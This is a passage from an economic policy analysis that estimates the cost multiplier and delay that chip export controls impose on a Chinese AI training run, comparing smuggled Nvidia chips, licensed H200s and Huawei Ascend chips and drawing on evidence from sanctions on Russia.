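energy: 5.98 × 700 ÷ 1,200 = 3.49

and the cost multiplier is

0.71 × 2.34 + 0.19 × 5.98 + 0.10 × 3.49 = 3.1.

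This assumes the rest of the server adds the same percentage to the chip price for both companies. If the 910C reaches only 28% utilization, the developer needs a quarter more chip-hours and the multiplier rises to 3.9.

| Utilization on 910Cs | At $16,400 per chip | At $26,000 per chip |
|---|---|---|
| 35%, as on B300s | 3.1 | 4.1 |
| 28% | 3.9 | 5.1 |
| 20%, with frequent failures | 5.5 | 7.2 |

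At late-2026 rents, a multiplier of 3.9 would raise the cost of the run from $127 million to about $500 million. The first $20 million of porting work would add another 0.16 to the multiplier. Every figure in the table would be half as large if the unrestricted developer also trained in a 16-bit format, as most developers still did in 2025, so the lack of FP8 handicaps the 910C as much as everything else combined.

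The 950DT supports FP8 but has no cost advantage. Training on it takes fewer chips, but each costs more than twice as much. At 28% utilization, the cost multiplier is about 4.9 if the chip draws as much power as the 910C. The multiplier for the 950PR would be only about 2.5 if developers could train on it as efficiently. Huawei did not design the 950PR for training, and its slower memory would probably reduce utilization, but some developers are likely to try it because it is so much cheaper.

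Huawei's next training chip, the 960DT, may change the estimate. ServerNews' *ИИ-ускорители Huawei Ascend 960DT с 288 Гбайт памяти* (2026) reports that it will arrive in the first quarter of 2027, with twice the 950DT's memory and 2.4 times its memory bandwidth. *Huawei pulls Ascend roadmap forward again* (Peddie, 2026) reports that Huawei has moved the chip forward by three quarters. The Straits Times says that each generation will double the computing power of the last, which would make the 960DT about as fast as an H200. The multiplier will fall only if the 960DT costs less than twice as much as the 950DT.

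### Whether enough chips exist

A 90-day run takes about 61,000 910Cs in the central case, and from 49,000 to 86,000 depending on utilization. The 61,000 chips and their servers would cost around $1.6 billion, compared with about $560 million for the B300 servers.

Huawei makes enough chips for a cluster of this size. McGuire cites estimates of 200,000 to 400,000 chips for 2025. For 2026, IFP's sources gave estimates from the equivalent of 310,000 to 800,000 910Cs, and McGuire assumed one million in his middle scenario. A single run would therefore use between 6% and 20% of Huawei's 2026 output. Huawei could make fewer chips if it used only Chinese-made memory. IFP expected China to produce enough HBM in 2026 for 275,000 910Cs, or four to five such clusters.

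The problem is getting so many chips to one developer. Blablová and Rahman note that dozens of companies share the supply and use much of it to run models. Demand has grown since then, and Huawei admitted in September 2026 that it couldn't keep up, according to Peddie. ByteDance, whose largest domestic supplier is Huawei, has also turned to smaller suppliers. Reuters' source said that one of them, Iluvatar CoreX, had doubled its planned 2026 deliveries to ByteDance to 100,000 chips and was giving up some it had intended to use itself.

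Renting chips could help a developer that can't place a large order. Huawei's cloud division planned to start renting out clusters of Ascend 950 chips in China on September 30, according to TechNode's *Huawei sets commercial launch dates for Ascend 950 AI cluster cloud service* (2026).

DeepSeek may soon have enough chips of its own for a large training run. The Straits Times reports that it plans to install at least 160,000 950DTs at a data center in Inner Mongolia. The chips would cost about $6 billion at September's price. At 28% utilization, they could complete the run of 10^26 operations in 26 days. DeepSeek intends to use them to run models, but *DeepSeek V5 reportedly targets Huawei Ascend 950 training in 2027* (Li, 2026) reports that the company also plans to make the 950 its core training hardware for its next major model. If that run is large enough, it will be the first real test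 of whether tens of thousands of Ascend chips can work together for months.

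## How much later the run happens

A developer that can afford the premium may still finish its training run later than an American competitor. It may have to wait for delivery, struggle to get enough chips into one cluster, train on slower chips, port its software or queue for China's limited supply. These delays can overlap. If a developer ports its software while it waits for chips, for example, only the longer delay adds to the total.

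### Run time on a fixed number of chips

The length of a run is

days = operations ÷ (number of chips × peak FLOP/s × utilization × 86,400),

where 86,400 is the number of seconds in a day. For 10^26 operations on 10,000 B300s, in FP8 at 35% utilization, this gives

10^26 ÷ (10,000 × 4.5 × 10^15 × 0.35 × 86,400) ≈ 73 days.

The table uses the same utilization for all Nvidia chips and 28% for Huawei's. The 910C trains in FP16 and the others in FP8.

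| Chip | Time on 10,000 chips | Time on 50,000 chips | Chips needed for 90 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| B300 | 73 days | 15 days | 8,200 |
| H200 | 167 days | 33 days | 18,600 |
| Ascend 950DT | 14 months | 83 days | 46,000 |
| Ascend 910C | 18 months | 110 days | 61,000 |
| H20 | 3.1 years | 7 months | 124,000 |

With 10,000 chips, a developer using H200s finishes three months later than one using B300s, and a developer using H20s finishes almost three years later. But weaker chips delay the run only if the developer can't get more of them. A company with 124,000 H20s would lose no time, although it would pay far more.

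Very large clusters also lose time to failures, and the table may be too optimistic about Huawei's chips. *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims* (Cunningham, 2026) estimated that 50,000 950DTs would take about 49 days to pre-train a model like Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, with a range of 33 to 146 days depending on utilization and time lost to failures. Moonshot has not disclosed how much data it used, so Cunningham assumed 35 trillion tokens, which puts the run at about 2.4 × 10^25 operations. At the same speed, 10^26 operations would take about 200 days instead of the 83 in the table, with the chips averaging only about 11% of their FP8 peak.

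By the same estimate, 50,000 GB300s would finish the smaller run in about five days. Cunningham concluded that a GB300 does eight to ten times as much training work as a 950DT, but the table implies a ratio of 5.6. If Cunningham is right, the 950DT's cost multiplier is 7 to 9 instead of 4.9, and the 160,000 chips DeepSeek plans to install would take about two months to finish the run instead of 26 days.

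The largest known training run on Chinese chips is Meituan's LongCat-2.0, which the company says used more than 50,000 of them. Meituan said the chips had less memory than an H800, which suggests they were the older Ascend 910B or something similar. Cunningham estimated that the run took about 10^25 operations, a tenth of the size considered here, and lasted about 33 days. Meituan has not published the run's length, utilization or failure rate. At the estimated rate, the same cluster would need about 11 months for 10^26 operations.

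### Waiting for delivery

American buyers also wait for chips. In November 2026, newly ordered B300s took 26 to 40 weeks to arrive, so an American company that started with no chips would finish a 90-day run 9 to 12 months after ordering. A Chinese company that already owned 10,000 H200s could start at once and finish in five and a half months.

The leading American developers already have chips, though. CSIS's *Securing the AGI Laurel* puts xAI's cluster in Memphis at about 100,000 chips. The relevant comparison is usually between an American company that can start training right away and a Chinese one that is still collecting hardware.

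The H200 is the best-documented case of slow delivery. Eleven months after Trump announced that he would allow sales, each large buyer had only about 10,000 chips, a little over half of what a 90-day run needs. US officials had issued the licenses by the end of May, so most of the delay after that came from Beijing. Attributing all eleven months to American export controls would overstate their effect.

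### Gathering enough chips in one place

China has more than enough chips in total. Finishing the run in 90 days would take 18,600 H100-equivalents. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers had brought 660,000 into China by the end of 2025, so the run would need 2.8% of them, or about 6% at the low end of Epoch's range.

CSIS argues that national chip totals matter less than whether at least one Chinese developer can concentrate enough chips. It projected that China would have 4.6 million AI chips at the end of 2025 and the United States 14.3 million, but judged that China could probably already build clusters of 100,000. These figures include chips of very different speeds and depend partly on delivery forecasts.

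At least one Chinese site is now large enough for the run. According to Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger*, a Huawei data center in Inner Mongolia has Ascend chips equivalent to about 81,000 H100s, or roughly 107,000 Ascend 910Cs. If the site's network can connect them all, they could complete the run in about 52 days. To finish in 90 days, a developer would need Huawei to reserve more than half of the site for the run.

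Smaller stocks of chips are hard to combine. Cunningham notes that chips from different Chinese makers use different software, communication systems and number formats, so they can't form one tightly synchronized cluster. A company can still use its smaller stocks for experiments and for running finished models, which frees its largest uniform cluster for the main run. Spreading a run over several data centers might also help. CSIS mentions reports that Chinese developers already do this, but says it would take breakthroughs in training methods that don't require every chip to stay synchronized.

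Cunningham notes that a developer also needs priority on a large cluster for many months, because it has to run many experiments besides the final training run. Borrowing one for 90 days is therefore not enough.

### The queue for Chinese chips

Huawei can't fill all its orders, and memory will limit its output for years. Epoch AI expects Nvidia to have 73 times as much usable high-bandwidth memory as Huawei in 2026 and 11 times as much in 2028. Over the same period, Nvidia's lead in computing power per gigabyte of memory grows from almost 3 times to 9 times. Multiplying the two 2028 figures puts Huawei's output of computing power at about 1% of Nvidia's. McGuire expects China's shortage to get worse because demand for computing power is growing exponentially.

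The wait depends on a developer's share of the supply. Suppose Huawei makes 600,000 910Cs a year and one company gets 5% of them, or 30,000. It would need two years to collect 61,000 chips and another 90 days to train. But developers regularly save the state of a run, so the company could start with its first chips and restart on a larger cluster as more arrived. If the chips arrive steadily, it finishes after about one year:

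√(2 × 15,060 ÷ 30,000) ≈ 1.0,

where 15,060 is the number of chip-years the run takes. The developer halves its delay this way, at the price of having no chips left for anything else.

The same arithmetic applies to China's national supply. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that about 10% of the world's AI computing power since 2022 has gone to China and 72% to the United States. They also report that the capacity added worldwide each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. A training run that finishes a year late is therefore much less impressive than it would have been on time.

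### Porting the software

Nobody has published a good measurement of how long it takes to move a training program from Nvidia to Huawei chips. Blablová and Rahman expected developers to keep preferring Western chips for at least the next few years, partly because of the software. DeepSeek's failed attempt to train a model on Huawei's Ascend chips in 2025 suggests that porting can delay even an expert team by months.

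Besides translating code, Meituan's engineers had to divide LongCat-2.0 among the chips in six ways and develop an additional method for one large part of the model. They also arranged the machines in groups of up to 48 with fast internal links, which the company says raised training throughput by about 30%. Other developers with similar models can copy some of this, so the second large run on these chips should take less preparation than the first.

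### Converting the premium into years

A developer that can't afford the premium can wait for chips to get cheaper. Suppose hardware price-performance grows at a rate g each year, and the cost multiplier stays at m. The developer can then do the run for what an unrestricted developer pays today after

years of waiting = ln(m) ÷ ln(1 + g).

Epoch AI found that Nvidia's GB300 delivers 37 times as much performance per dollar as its P100 did in 2016. Over nine years, that is

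37^(1/9) ≈ 1.49,

or growth of 49% a year. This matches the rate that Epoch AI found for all the AI chips sold from 2023 through 2025, which had a 90% interval of 36% to 66%. For a multiplier of 1.45, the estimate for legal H200s at ordinary prices, the wait is

ln(1.45) ÷ ln(1.49) ≈ 0.93 years.

| Source of chips | Cost multiplier | Wait at 36% a year | At 49% | At 66% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H800, highest estimate for slower links | 1.18 | 6 months | 5 months | 4 months |
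| H200 at ordinary prices | 1.45 | 1.2 years | 0.9 years | 0.7 years |
| Smuggled B300 at a markup of 5 | 3.8 | 4.3 years | 3.3 years | 2.6 years |
| H20, compared with the B300 | 6.4 | 6.0 years | 4.7 years | 3.7 years |

Adding the years in this table to the cost would count the same disadvantage twice, because a developer either pays the premium or waits for it to shrink. A developer with enough money and a willing seller doesn't have to wait.

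Two errors in how the rate accounts for number formats nearly cancel out. Epoch AI's measure includes the GB300's FP4 speed, which inflates its score by a factor of about 1.5, but it leaves out the gain from switching from 16-bit to 8-bit training, which doubles operations per second. Correcting both errors gives an improvement of about 49-fold, or 54% a year.

The conversion also assumes that the restricted developer benefits from the improvement. If the H200 remained the best chip that developer could buy and never got cheaper, waiting would not help, and the developer's multiplier would rise from 1.45 to 2.2 after one year and 3.2 after two as unrestricted developers moved to better chips.

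Progress is also uneven. Epoch AI found that price-performance grew only 6% a year from 2023 to mid-2024, then roughly doubled each year as buyers moved to Blackwell chips. A multiplier of 1.45 would equal a delay of more than six years at the first rate and about six months at the second. The 49% rate is therefore usable for waits of several years but is a poor guide to any particular year.

### Why waiting did not pay in 2026

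The price of training rose in 2026 with B300 rents. A Chinese developer with a multiplier of 1.45 would have paid $116 million for the run in November 2025, less than the $127 million an unrestricted developer paid a year later. When prices rise, g is negative and the formula can't give a meaningful delay, because waiting never makes the run affordable.

Waiting was even worse for buyers on the gray market. In late 2025, the markup on a B300 server was at most 1.4. That gives a multiplier of about 1.28, which converts to a wait of seven or eight months. A developer that waited that long would have found in the summer of 2026 that the price had doubled.

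The long-term trend may not have ended. Epoch AI's series uses purchase prices and stops at the end of 2025. The American price of a B300 server rose only about 10% between late 2025 and April 2026. Rents can rise much faster than purchase prices when companies need capacity immediately. If new chips and factories relieve the shortage, price-performance could catch up quickly, as it did after mid-2024.

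### What better algorithms change

Better algorithms let a developer reach the same ability with fewer operations. *Kimi K3 Reveals How a Giant Frontier AI Model Works* describes one example, a change to how a model's layers use the output of earlier layers. The article reports that in Moonshot's experiments, a model with this change matched a standard one with 20% less training computation. If the saving held for larger models, a training run that used to need 10^26 operations would need 8 × 10^25 to reach the same ability, and 10,000 H200s would finish it in 134 days instead of 167.

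A run fixed at 10^26 operations would still take 167 days, but it would produce a better model.

The wait for a given ability is therefore shorter than the wait for a given number of operations. Suppose algorithms halve the operations needed each year while hardware improves by 49%. The cost of that ability then falls by a factor of almost three a year. A cost multiplier of 1.45 means a delay of four months instead of eleven, and a multiplier of 3.8 means about 15 months instead of more than three years. The halving is only an example, but any steady progress in algorithms shortens the wait. American developers benefit as well, so they will have better models by the time the Chinese developer catches up with today's best.

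### How far behind Chinese models are

Several groups have measured how far open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, lag behind proprietary ones. The best open-weight models are Chinese. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures each model's lag from the day a public proprietary model first reached its score on an index of general ability. Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when its weights came out and 93 days behind a month later, on December 3, 2026, because the lag grows every day until a better open model appears.

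Other measurements give longer lags, especially in cybersecurity:

| Test | Date | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| General ability, Epoch AI | October 2025 | About 3 months |
| General ability, Epoch AI | January–May 2026 | 4 months on average |
| Reasoning about furniture assembly, Epoch AI | September 2026 | About 7 months |
| Cybersecurity, Epoch AI | October 2026 | 6–7 months |

Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists all four results. The cybersecurity figure is for GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* found it to be the best open-weight model on these tests. The British government's AI Security Institute found a similar gap. Its *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* puts GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro four to seven months behind, compared with six to ten months for open models through most of 2025.

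The shorter lag estimates may be too low. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis on the forum LessWrong, found that the gap is almost twice as large on private benchmarks, whose questions developers can't train on, as on public ones. Doubling Raschka's three months gives six, close to the cybersecurity figures. According to the same analysis, tests can also overstate the gap, because some testers run open models through outside companies, and if those companies run them badly, the models look worse than they are.

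### Why the lag is not the delay from export controls

At least some of the Chinese lag would probably exist without export controls, since a company can also trail the frontier because of its strategy, its data or its staff. Amazon could buy any chip it wanted, but its Ergo, the leading US open-weight model, was 175 days behind the frontier when its weights came out on December 1, 2026, according to Raschka. That is almost three times as far behind as Kimi K3.1 Pro was at its release.

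A short lag doesn't show that the controls had little effect either. The index compares what models can do, while this section estimates the delay in reaching a fixed number of operations. If Cunningham's estimate is right, Kimi K3 took only about a quarter of 10^26 operations, yet it was 95 days behind at release. Moonshot may have made up for a shortage of chips with a more efficient design, and if so, it might have done even better with more chips.

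Chinese developers also trained these models on chips the controls had failed to keep from them, including chips rented abroad, smuggled in or stockpiled before each ban. The lag in late 2026 is therefore weak evidence of how they would do with the November 2026 rule on remote access in full force. The measurements also cover only public models, and Raschka points out that American companies may have had stronger private models for months before releasing them.

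A developer can lag by only three months even if export controls add a cost that it would take three years of waiting to avoid. Instead of waiting, the developer can pay the extra cost, train a smaller model or use better algorithms, and Chinese companies have done all three.

### What Chinese developers say about the shortage

The most detailed statement comes from a leaked transcript of a four-hour meeting between DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, and investors in May 2026. The business news site Huxiu (虎嗅网) published the text in *梁文锋投资者交流会* (2026), with a warning that neither Liang nor DeepSeek had confirmed it and that speech-recognition software might have got numbers wrong. DeepSeek's reaction suggests it is at least partly genuine. *DeepSeek said to tell backers of funding pause after viral posts* (Fan and Li, 2026) reported that the company suspended its next fundraising round days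 after the remarks spread. Cunningham adds that Liang was reportedly frustrated that a confidential discussion had become public.

According to the transcript, DeepSeek had computing power equivalent to about 20,000 Nvidia H-series chips, roughly a tenth of what the leading American companies had. Liang called computing power the main gap between the two countries and argued that even the talent gap came largely from having too few chips for experiments. He said the bottleneck for Chinese chips was manufacturing capacity, and he did not consider software a lasting obstacle.

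If the 20,000 chips are equivalent to H100s, DeepSeek could complete the run of 10^26 operations in 84 days by using them for nothing else. If the final run takes a fifth of the computation needed to develop a model, the whole project would occupy all of them for about 14 months. TechNews' *DeepSeek 創辦人梁文鋒放話華為一年就可擺脫輝達，美中差距只在算力* (2026) also reports Liang saying that larger models would take far more computing power than DeepSeek could get.

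Reports of Liang Wenfeng's remarks to investors disagree about how far behind China is. *梁文锋3万字融资会议实录（金句版）* (凤凰網科技, 2026) gives 12 to 18 months and reports that DeepSeek was working with a twentieth of the computing power. *DeepSeek's Liang Wenfeng says China trails US AI* (Li, 2026) gives six to 18 months. Both estimates are longer than most of the measured lags, perhaps because Liang was thinking of unreleased American models. He also had a reason to stress hardware, since investors may worry less about a shortage of chips than of talent.

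Money does not seem to have been the problem. Momentum Works' *Full transcript of DeepSeek founder Liang Wenfeng’s fundraising meeting* says DeepSeek raised 50 billion yuan (over $7 billion) that month, 40% of it from Liang himself. The total is more than twice what 1,020 B300 servers would cost at five times the American price. Liang had already blamed chip bans rather than money in 2024, and other Chinese technology leaders were lowering expectations by January 2026, according to eWeek's *China’s AI Industry Confronts Compute Gap With US* (2026).

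There is much less evidence that developers postponed particular training runs for lack of chips. The clearest case of a hardware problem setting back a run is DeepSeek's attempt to train on Ascend, a Chinese chip that the government had pushed the company to use. The suspension in July 2026 delayed a funding round, but it is not evidence of a delayed run. Companies rarely announce when they plan to start training, so most postponements would leave no public trace.

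## The combined premium on a run of 10^26 operations

A restricted developer pays 1.4 to 10 times as much for the run as an unrestricted one, depending on where its chips come from. The table compares all the sources against the late-2026 baseline of $127 million, with chip counts that assume the developer wants to finish in 90 days.

| Source of chips | Cost multiplier | Cost of the run | Chips | Main uncertainty |
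|---|---|---|---|---|
| B300, unrestricted | 1.0 | $127 million | 8,200 | Rental indexes disagree |
| B300, smuggled at a markup of 1.5 | 1.4 | $172 million | 8,200 | Price last seen in early 2026 |
| B300, smuggled at a markup of 2 | 1.7 | $217 million | 8,200 | Price last seen in mid-2026 |
| B300, smuggled at a markup of 5 | 3.8 | $488 million | 8,200 | Quotes come from small orders |
| H200 at American prices | 1.45 | $184 million | 18,600 | Purchase prices give 1.8 to 2.1 |
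| H800 from old stock | 1.45–1.7 | $184–217 million | 18,600–22,000 | Time lost to slow links |
| Ascend 910C | 3.9 | $500 million | 61,000 | Utilization on a large cluster |
| H20 | 6.4 | $813 million | 124,000 | Share of reinforcement learning |
| V100, no license needed | 10.0 | $1.27 billion | 295,000 | Whether so many are for sale |

The H800's slow links add at most 18% to a run. Its multiplier in the table is higher because it is measured against the B300 instead of the H100, and because the table gives the H800 the same value as an H200, which does arithmetic at the same speed.

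A new buyer in December 2026 could not use most of the cheaper sources. H800s and H200s were hardly available, and nobody in China was offering B300 servers at twice the American price. A company that had to buy its whole cluster that month could choose smuggled B300s or 910Cs. The multiplier was 2.4 to 4.2 for smuggled B300s, at the likely markups of 3 to 5.5, and about 3.9 for 910Cs. A year earlier, the multiplier for smuggled B300s would have been 1.3 or less.

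Huawei's chips also put a limit on what a sensible buyer would pay a smuggler. The run costs the same on B300s as on 910Cs when

0.71 × markup + 0.29 = 3.9,

which gives a markup of 5.1. The quotes of November and early December 2026 were between 5 and 6. This may be a coincidence, because 910Cs are scarce too and many buyers want B300s for running models. But it suggests that markups can't rise much further as long as developers can get Ascend chips instead.

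### Half old stock, half smuggled chips

Few companies get all their chips from one source. Suppose a developer does half of the operations on H800s that it bought in 2023 and the other half on smuggled B300s at a markup of 5. It needs about 10,000 H800s and 4,100 B300s, and its software has to give each group work in proportion to its speed. With a multiplier of 1.6 for the H800s, the whole run has a multiplier of

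0.5 × 1.6 + 0.5 × 3.84 = 2.7

and costs about $345 million. This is an average, and it is a poor guide to what the developer should do next. If the developer makes the run 10% larger, its H800s are already busy, so it has to buy more smuggled B300s. The extra operations cost $49 million, while the average would suggest $35 million. A second run at the same time would cost $488 million.

The developer could also sell the old chips, so their resale value belongs in the calculation. If H800s cost as much per unit of training speed as smuggled B300s, as A100s did in June 2026, a server that cost $285,000 at launch is worth about $1.2 million when a B300 server costs $2.75 million. With that value in the formula, the H800 half has a multiplier of

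0.71 × 5 + 0.19 × 2.25 + 0.10 × 1.52 = 4.1,

slightly more than the smuggled half, because H800s need more networking and power for the same work. The developer's accounts might show that the controls made the run 2.7 times as expensive. Its managers, choosing between training a model and selling the chips, face a multiplier of about 4.

### Which assumptions matter most

The next table varies one assumption at a time for three sources of chips. For the smuggled B300, it starts from a markup of 4, which is close to the central estimate for late 2026.

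| Assumption changed | Smuggled B300 | H200 | Ascend 910C |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.1 | 1.45 | 3.9 |
| Chip price: markup of 3 to 5.5; H200 purchase prices; $26,000 for a 910C | 2.4–4.2 | 1.8–2.1 | 5.1 |
| Restricted developer's utilization a fifth lower | 3.9 | 1.8 | 4.9 |
| Restricted developer's hardware lasts six years instead of four | 2.1 | 1.0 | 2.8 |
| Restricted developer's hardware lasts two and a half years instead of four | 4.9 | 2.2 | 6.0 |
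| Unrestricted developer does half its training in FP4 | 3.1 | 2.2 | 5.9 |
| Unrestricted developer does all its training in FP4 | 3.1 | 4.4 | 11.8 |

FP4 changes the multiplier most for H200s and Ascend chips, which can't use the format. It doesn't change the multiplier for smuggled B300s, because both developers have the same chip. If American companies learn to train in FP4, smuggled Blackwell chips will become much more valuable in China, and the markup on them will probably rise.

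For smuggled chips, the markup and the life of the hardware affect the premium most. Each additional multiple of the American price adds 0.71 to the multiplier, or about $90 million. The rows on hardware life spread the price of servers and networks evenly over the years developers use them. A chip design is used in the world's largest training runs for about four years. A Chinese owner might use a server for longer because replacing it is so expensive. But Nvidia doesn't service smuggled machines, and if a server breaks down early, its price is spread over fewer years.

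Utilization affects the multiplier only when it differs between the two developers. If it fell from 35% to 20% for both, the run would cost each of them 75% more, but the multiplier would stay the same.

### Checking the result against published costs

DeepSeek's V3 run is the best available check. At the speed its engineers measured and the $2 an hour they assumed, a run of 10^26 operations on H800s would cost $144 million, compared with $91 million for the unrestricted run at late-2025 rents. The ratio of 1.6 is within the range for the H800. The match is partly luck, because the two prices come from different years and DeepSeek's low hourly price happens to offset its lower chip utilization. Its chips reached 19% of their FP8 peak, while the baseline assumes 35%.

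V3 cost only $5.576 million because the run was small, at about 3% of 10^26 operations. That figure alone can't show whether the premium was low, because the premium also depends on what an unrestricted developer would have paid for the same run. The unrestricted cost would have been $4.7 million if the multiplier was 1.18, or $1.4 million if it was 4. Determining the multiplier requires evidence about chip prices and speeds.

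The price of using a model is even weaker evidence. *Silent Saboteurs*, a report from the research firm Rhodium Group (Goujon, Reynolds and Larsen, 2025), compared the prices of DeepSeek's R1 and OpenAI's o1, two models with similar reasoning ability. DeepSeek charged $2.19 per million tokens of output and OpenAI charged $60. But Nebius, a cloud company outside China, offered R1 for $2.40, so most of the saving came from the model's design and was also available to companies with unrestricted chips.

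DeepSeek charged slightly less than Nebius, but its chips may still have cost more, because Goujon and colleagues think it was selling at a very thin margin or even a loss. A small premium on running models would also be a poor guide to the premium on training, because the H20 is good at running models.

### Who pays the premium

The developer pays the premium first, $218 million in the mixed case above, with money from its investors. Most of the markup on a smuggled server goes to resellers and the trading companies that obtain it. The part that Chinese middlemen keep stays in the country, so China as a whole loses somewhat less than the developer does. Training on Ascend chips, by contrast, costs more because it uses factory capacity, cables and electricity that a better chip wouldn't need.

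Subsidies can move the premium from companies to taxpayers. Chinese cities give startups computing vouchers that cover part of the cost of renting chips. The Financial Times reported in 2024 that a voucher was typically worth $140,000 to $280,000. Vouchers can help a startup adapt an existing model, but at the Chinese rent of April 2026, even $280,000 would pay for only about 60,000 B300-hours, or 0.3% of the run.

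Cheap electricity reduces the premium only slightly. The Financial Times reported in November 2025 that local governments were cutting power bills by up to half for some large data centers that used Chinese chips. If energy makes up 10% of the cost of the unrestricted run, a 50% discount would save about $28 million on the 910C run and lower its multiplier from 3.9 to 3.7. At 8 cents per kilowatt-hour, electricity is a much smaller part of the cost, and the discount would save only about $4 million. The discount makes Ascend chips a little more attractive compared with Nvidia's, which may be its main purpose.

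The largest subsidies go to chipmaking. The Chinese government has committed well over $150 billion to semiconductors from 2014 through 2030, according to a Semiconductor Industry Association estimate cited by The Cipher Brief, a national security news site. That is about $9 billion a year. Some of this money lowers the price of Ascend chips, so a run costs China more than it costs the developer. If the state covered 30% of the cost of each 910C server, the multiplier would be 3.9 for the developer and 4.8 for China.

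IFP expected Beijing to pay part of the premium on H200s directly. It assumed up to $15 billion in subsidies when forecasting how many chips China would buy, though Beijing has not announced such a program. The full $15 billion would cover the premium on about 260 runs on H200s, at $57 million each, or on about 40 runs on B300s at a markup of 5.

### One run or total capacity

On these figures, a rich country can afford one restricted run. At a markup of 5, the premium is about $360 million, or 5% of what DeepSeek reportedly raised from investors in May 2026. IFP argues that if the controls matter, it must be because they limit how many runs, experiments and users China's chips can support. It expects a country with more computing power to try more designs, support more AI companies and let its models work on each question for longer.

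As a rough calculation, suppose ten Chinese companies each make two runs of 10^26 operations a year, and final runs account for a fifth of their research computing. Together they would need 100 times as many operations each year as a single run takes. At a markup of 5, the premium would be $36 billion a year, more than twice the subsidy in IFP's forecasts. The work would also occupy about 460,000 H100-equivalents all year, or 70% of the capacity that Epoch AI thinks smugglers had brought into China by the end of 2025. The companies would need more capacity to serve their users.

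More money would not solve the shortage, at least not quickly. So few servers are for sale that a subsidy for buying smuggled chips would mostly raise their price further, although a higher price might attract more smugglers. A subsidy for Ascend chips would also mostly raise prices while Huawei can't fill its orders.

Other analysts think the premium itself holds Chinese companies back. James Sanders, a researcher at the Center for a New American Security, told The Cipher Brief that even with the current level of smuggling, the controls "impose a large differential cost on China's AI development". In the same article, Martijn Rasser of the Special Competitive Studies Project says the aim should be to make evasion costly, risky and limited in scale.

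The premium can decide whether a smaller company trains a model of this size. On H200s at late-2025 prices, the run would have taken 94% of MiniMax's yearly budget for research computing, compared with about two-thirds on unrestricted B300s. On B300s at a markup of 5, it would have taken about two and a half times the budget. The Standard reports that by April 2026 some Chinese companies could not afford B300 servers and were looking into renting instead. The price of the servers has since roughly tripled, and renting abroad on a large scale now requires a US license.

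The Chatham House commentary *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) doubts that either effect will be enough. Citing DeepSeek, it argues that better algorithms are becoming more important relative to raw computing power, though it accepts that the controls limit Chinese companies' computing resources. But American companies can use better algorithms too, so the multiplier stays the same. Rasser answers that a developer at the frontier needs both efficiency and a great deal of computing power.

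The evidence for a limit on total capacity is stronger. Even China's largest internet companies received only about a tenth of the H200s they had licenses to buy, though Beijing caused most of that shortage. The premium deters smaller companies, but it is high in late 2026 largely because total supply is limited.

### What Russia pays for restricted goods

Russia offers the best evidence of what happens to prices when a large country loses legal access to technology. After it invaded Ukraine in February 2022, the United States, the European Union, Japan and others banned exports of thousands of products to it. Economists have since measured what Russian importers pay, although mostly for ordinary electronics and machine parts. In these studies a "premium" is the extra price, so a premium of 300% is a markup of 4.

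*Working Around Sanctions* (Emlinger and Lefebvre, 2025), a study from the French research center CEPII, compared what Russia paid for the same product from the same country before and after the invasion. Prices rose 13% on average, but 122% for strategic products, which Russia uses in weapons. The study concludes that most of the overall rise came from exporters raising their profit margins. But for strategic products from countries that had not sanctioned Russia, the relative cost of shipping and insurance also rose 53%, so margins probably explain less of the price increase for those products.

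*From sanctions to price surges* (Korhonen and Simola, 2025), a Bank of Finland study, found that Russia paid more even for goods from countries that had imposed no sanctions. The median price of sanctioned goods from China rose 87% between 2021 and 2024, compared with 9% for sanctioned goods from other countries, according to a report on the study, *Despite their 'no limits' friendship, Russia is paying a nearly 90% markup* (Ma, 2025). Ukrinform's *China raises prices on military-related exports to Russia due to sanctions* cites the same study for an average rise of 75% across 14 supplier countries. The 9% and the 75% are hard to reconcile unless Chinese goods dominate the average.

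The highest figure comes from *Russian CHP Imports Tracker* (Risinger and Hilgenstock, 2026), a Kyiv School of Economics study of 50 types of goods that matter most to Russia's arms industry. In 2025 Russia paid China about 300% more for these goods than China's other customers did. But Russia's premium over world prices, across all its suppliers, was below 50% for most of the war. Both results can be true because Chinese exporters charge many of their other customers less than the world price. Russia already paid China a premium in 2021, so sanctions didn't cause all of it, and the study makes no claim about causes.

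The last column of the table shows what each figure would mean for the training run if Russian buyers paid the same markup on B300 servers.

| Study | Price comparison | Markup | Cost multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risinger and Hilgenstock | Russia's price from all suppliers and the world price | Under 1.5 | Under 1.4 |
| Korhonen and Simola | Sanctioned goods from China, 2024 and 2021 | 1.9 | 1.6 |
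| Emlinger and Lefebvre | Strategic products, after and before the invasion | 2.2 | 1.9 |
| Risinger and Hilgenstock | China's price for Russia and for other customers, 2025 | 4 | 3.1 |

The markup on ordinary computer chips seems to be near the low end. Risinger and Hilgenstock found China's smallest premiums in integrated circuits and other electronics. TechSpot reports that Rikor, a Russian computer maker, bought over 120,000 processors in 2024, about 30% more than the year before. Fudzilla reports that suppliers were telling Russian buyers to expect prices to rise only 10% to 12% in 2025. Processors are small, many distributors around the world stock them, and sellers can hide them under vague customs labels.

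*How (and How Many) Western Chips are Getting to Russia?* (Kossek and Stewart, 2024) did find a rising cost for chips in 2022 and 2023, when Russia's spending on integrated circuits rose while the total weight of its imports fell slightly. Part of the increase could reflect a shift to more expensive chips, since weight is a crude measure of quantity. Chinese brands made up less than 10% of these imports, so Russia still relied on Western chips, which mostly came through Hong Kong and China.

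### AI servers in Russia and Iran

There is much less evidence about AI chips. The Russian server maker YADRO announced in February 2026 that it supported the H200 and had tested servers with up to four of them (www1.ru, 2026). Some H200s are evidently reaching Russia, but the announcement doesn't include a price or quantity. The evidence for Iran is mostly anecdotal. A vendor in Shenzhen's electronics market told The Washington Post that Russians and Iranians had been buying from him for four or five years (Shalev, 2026, *Banned Nvidia Chips Are Still on Sale in Shenzhen*). He didn't say what they paid.

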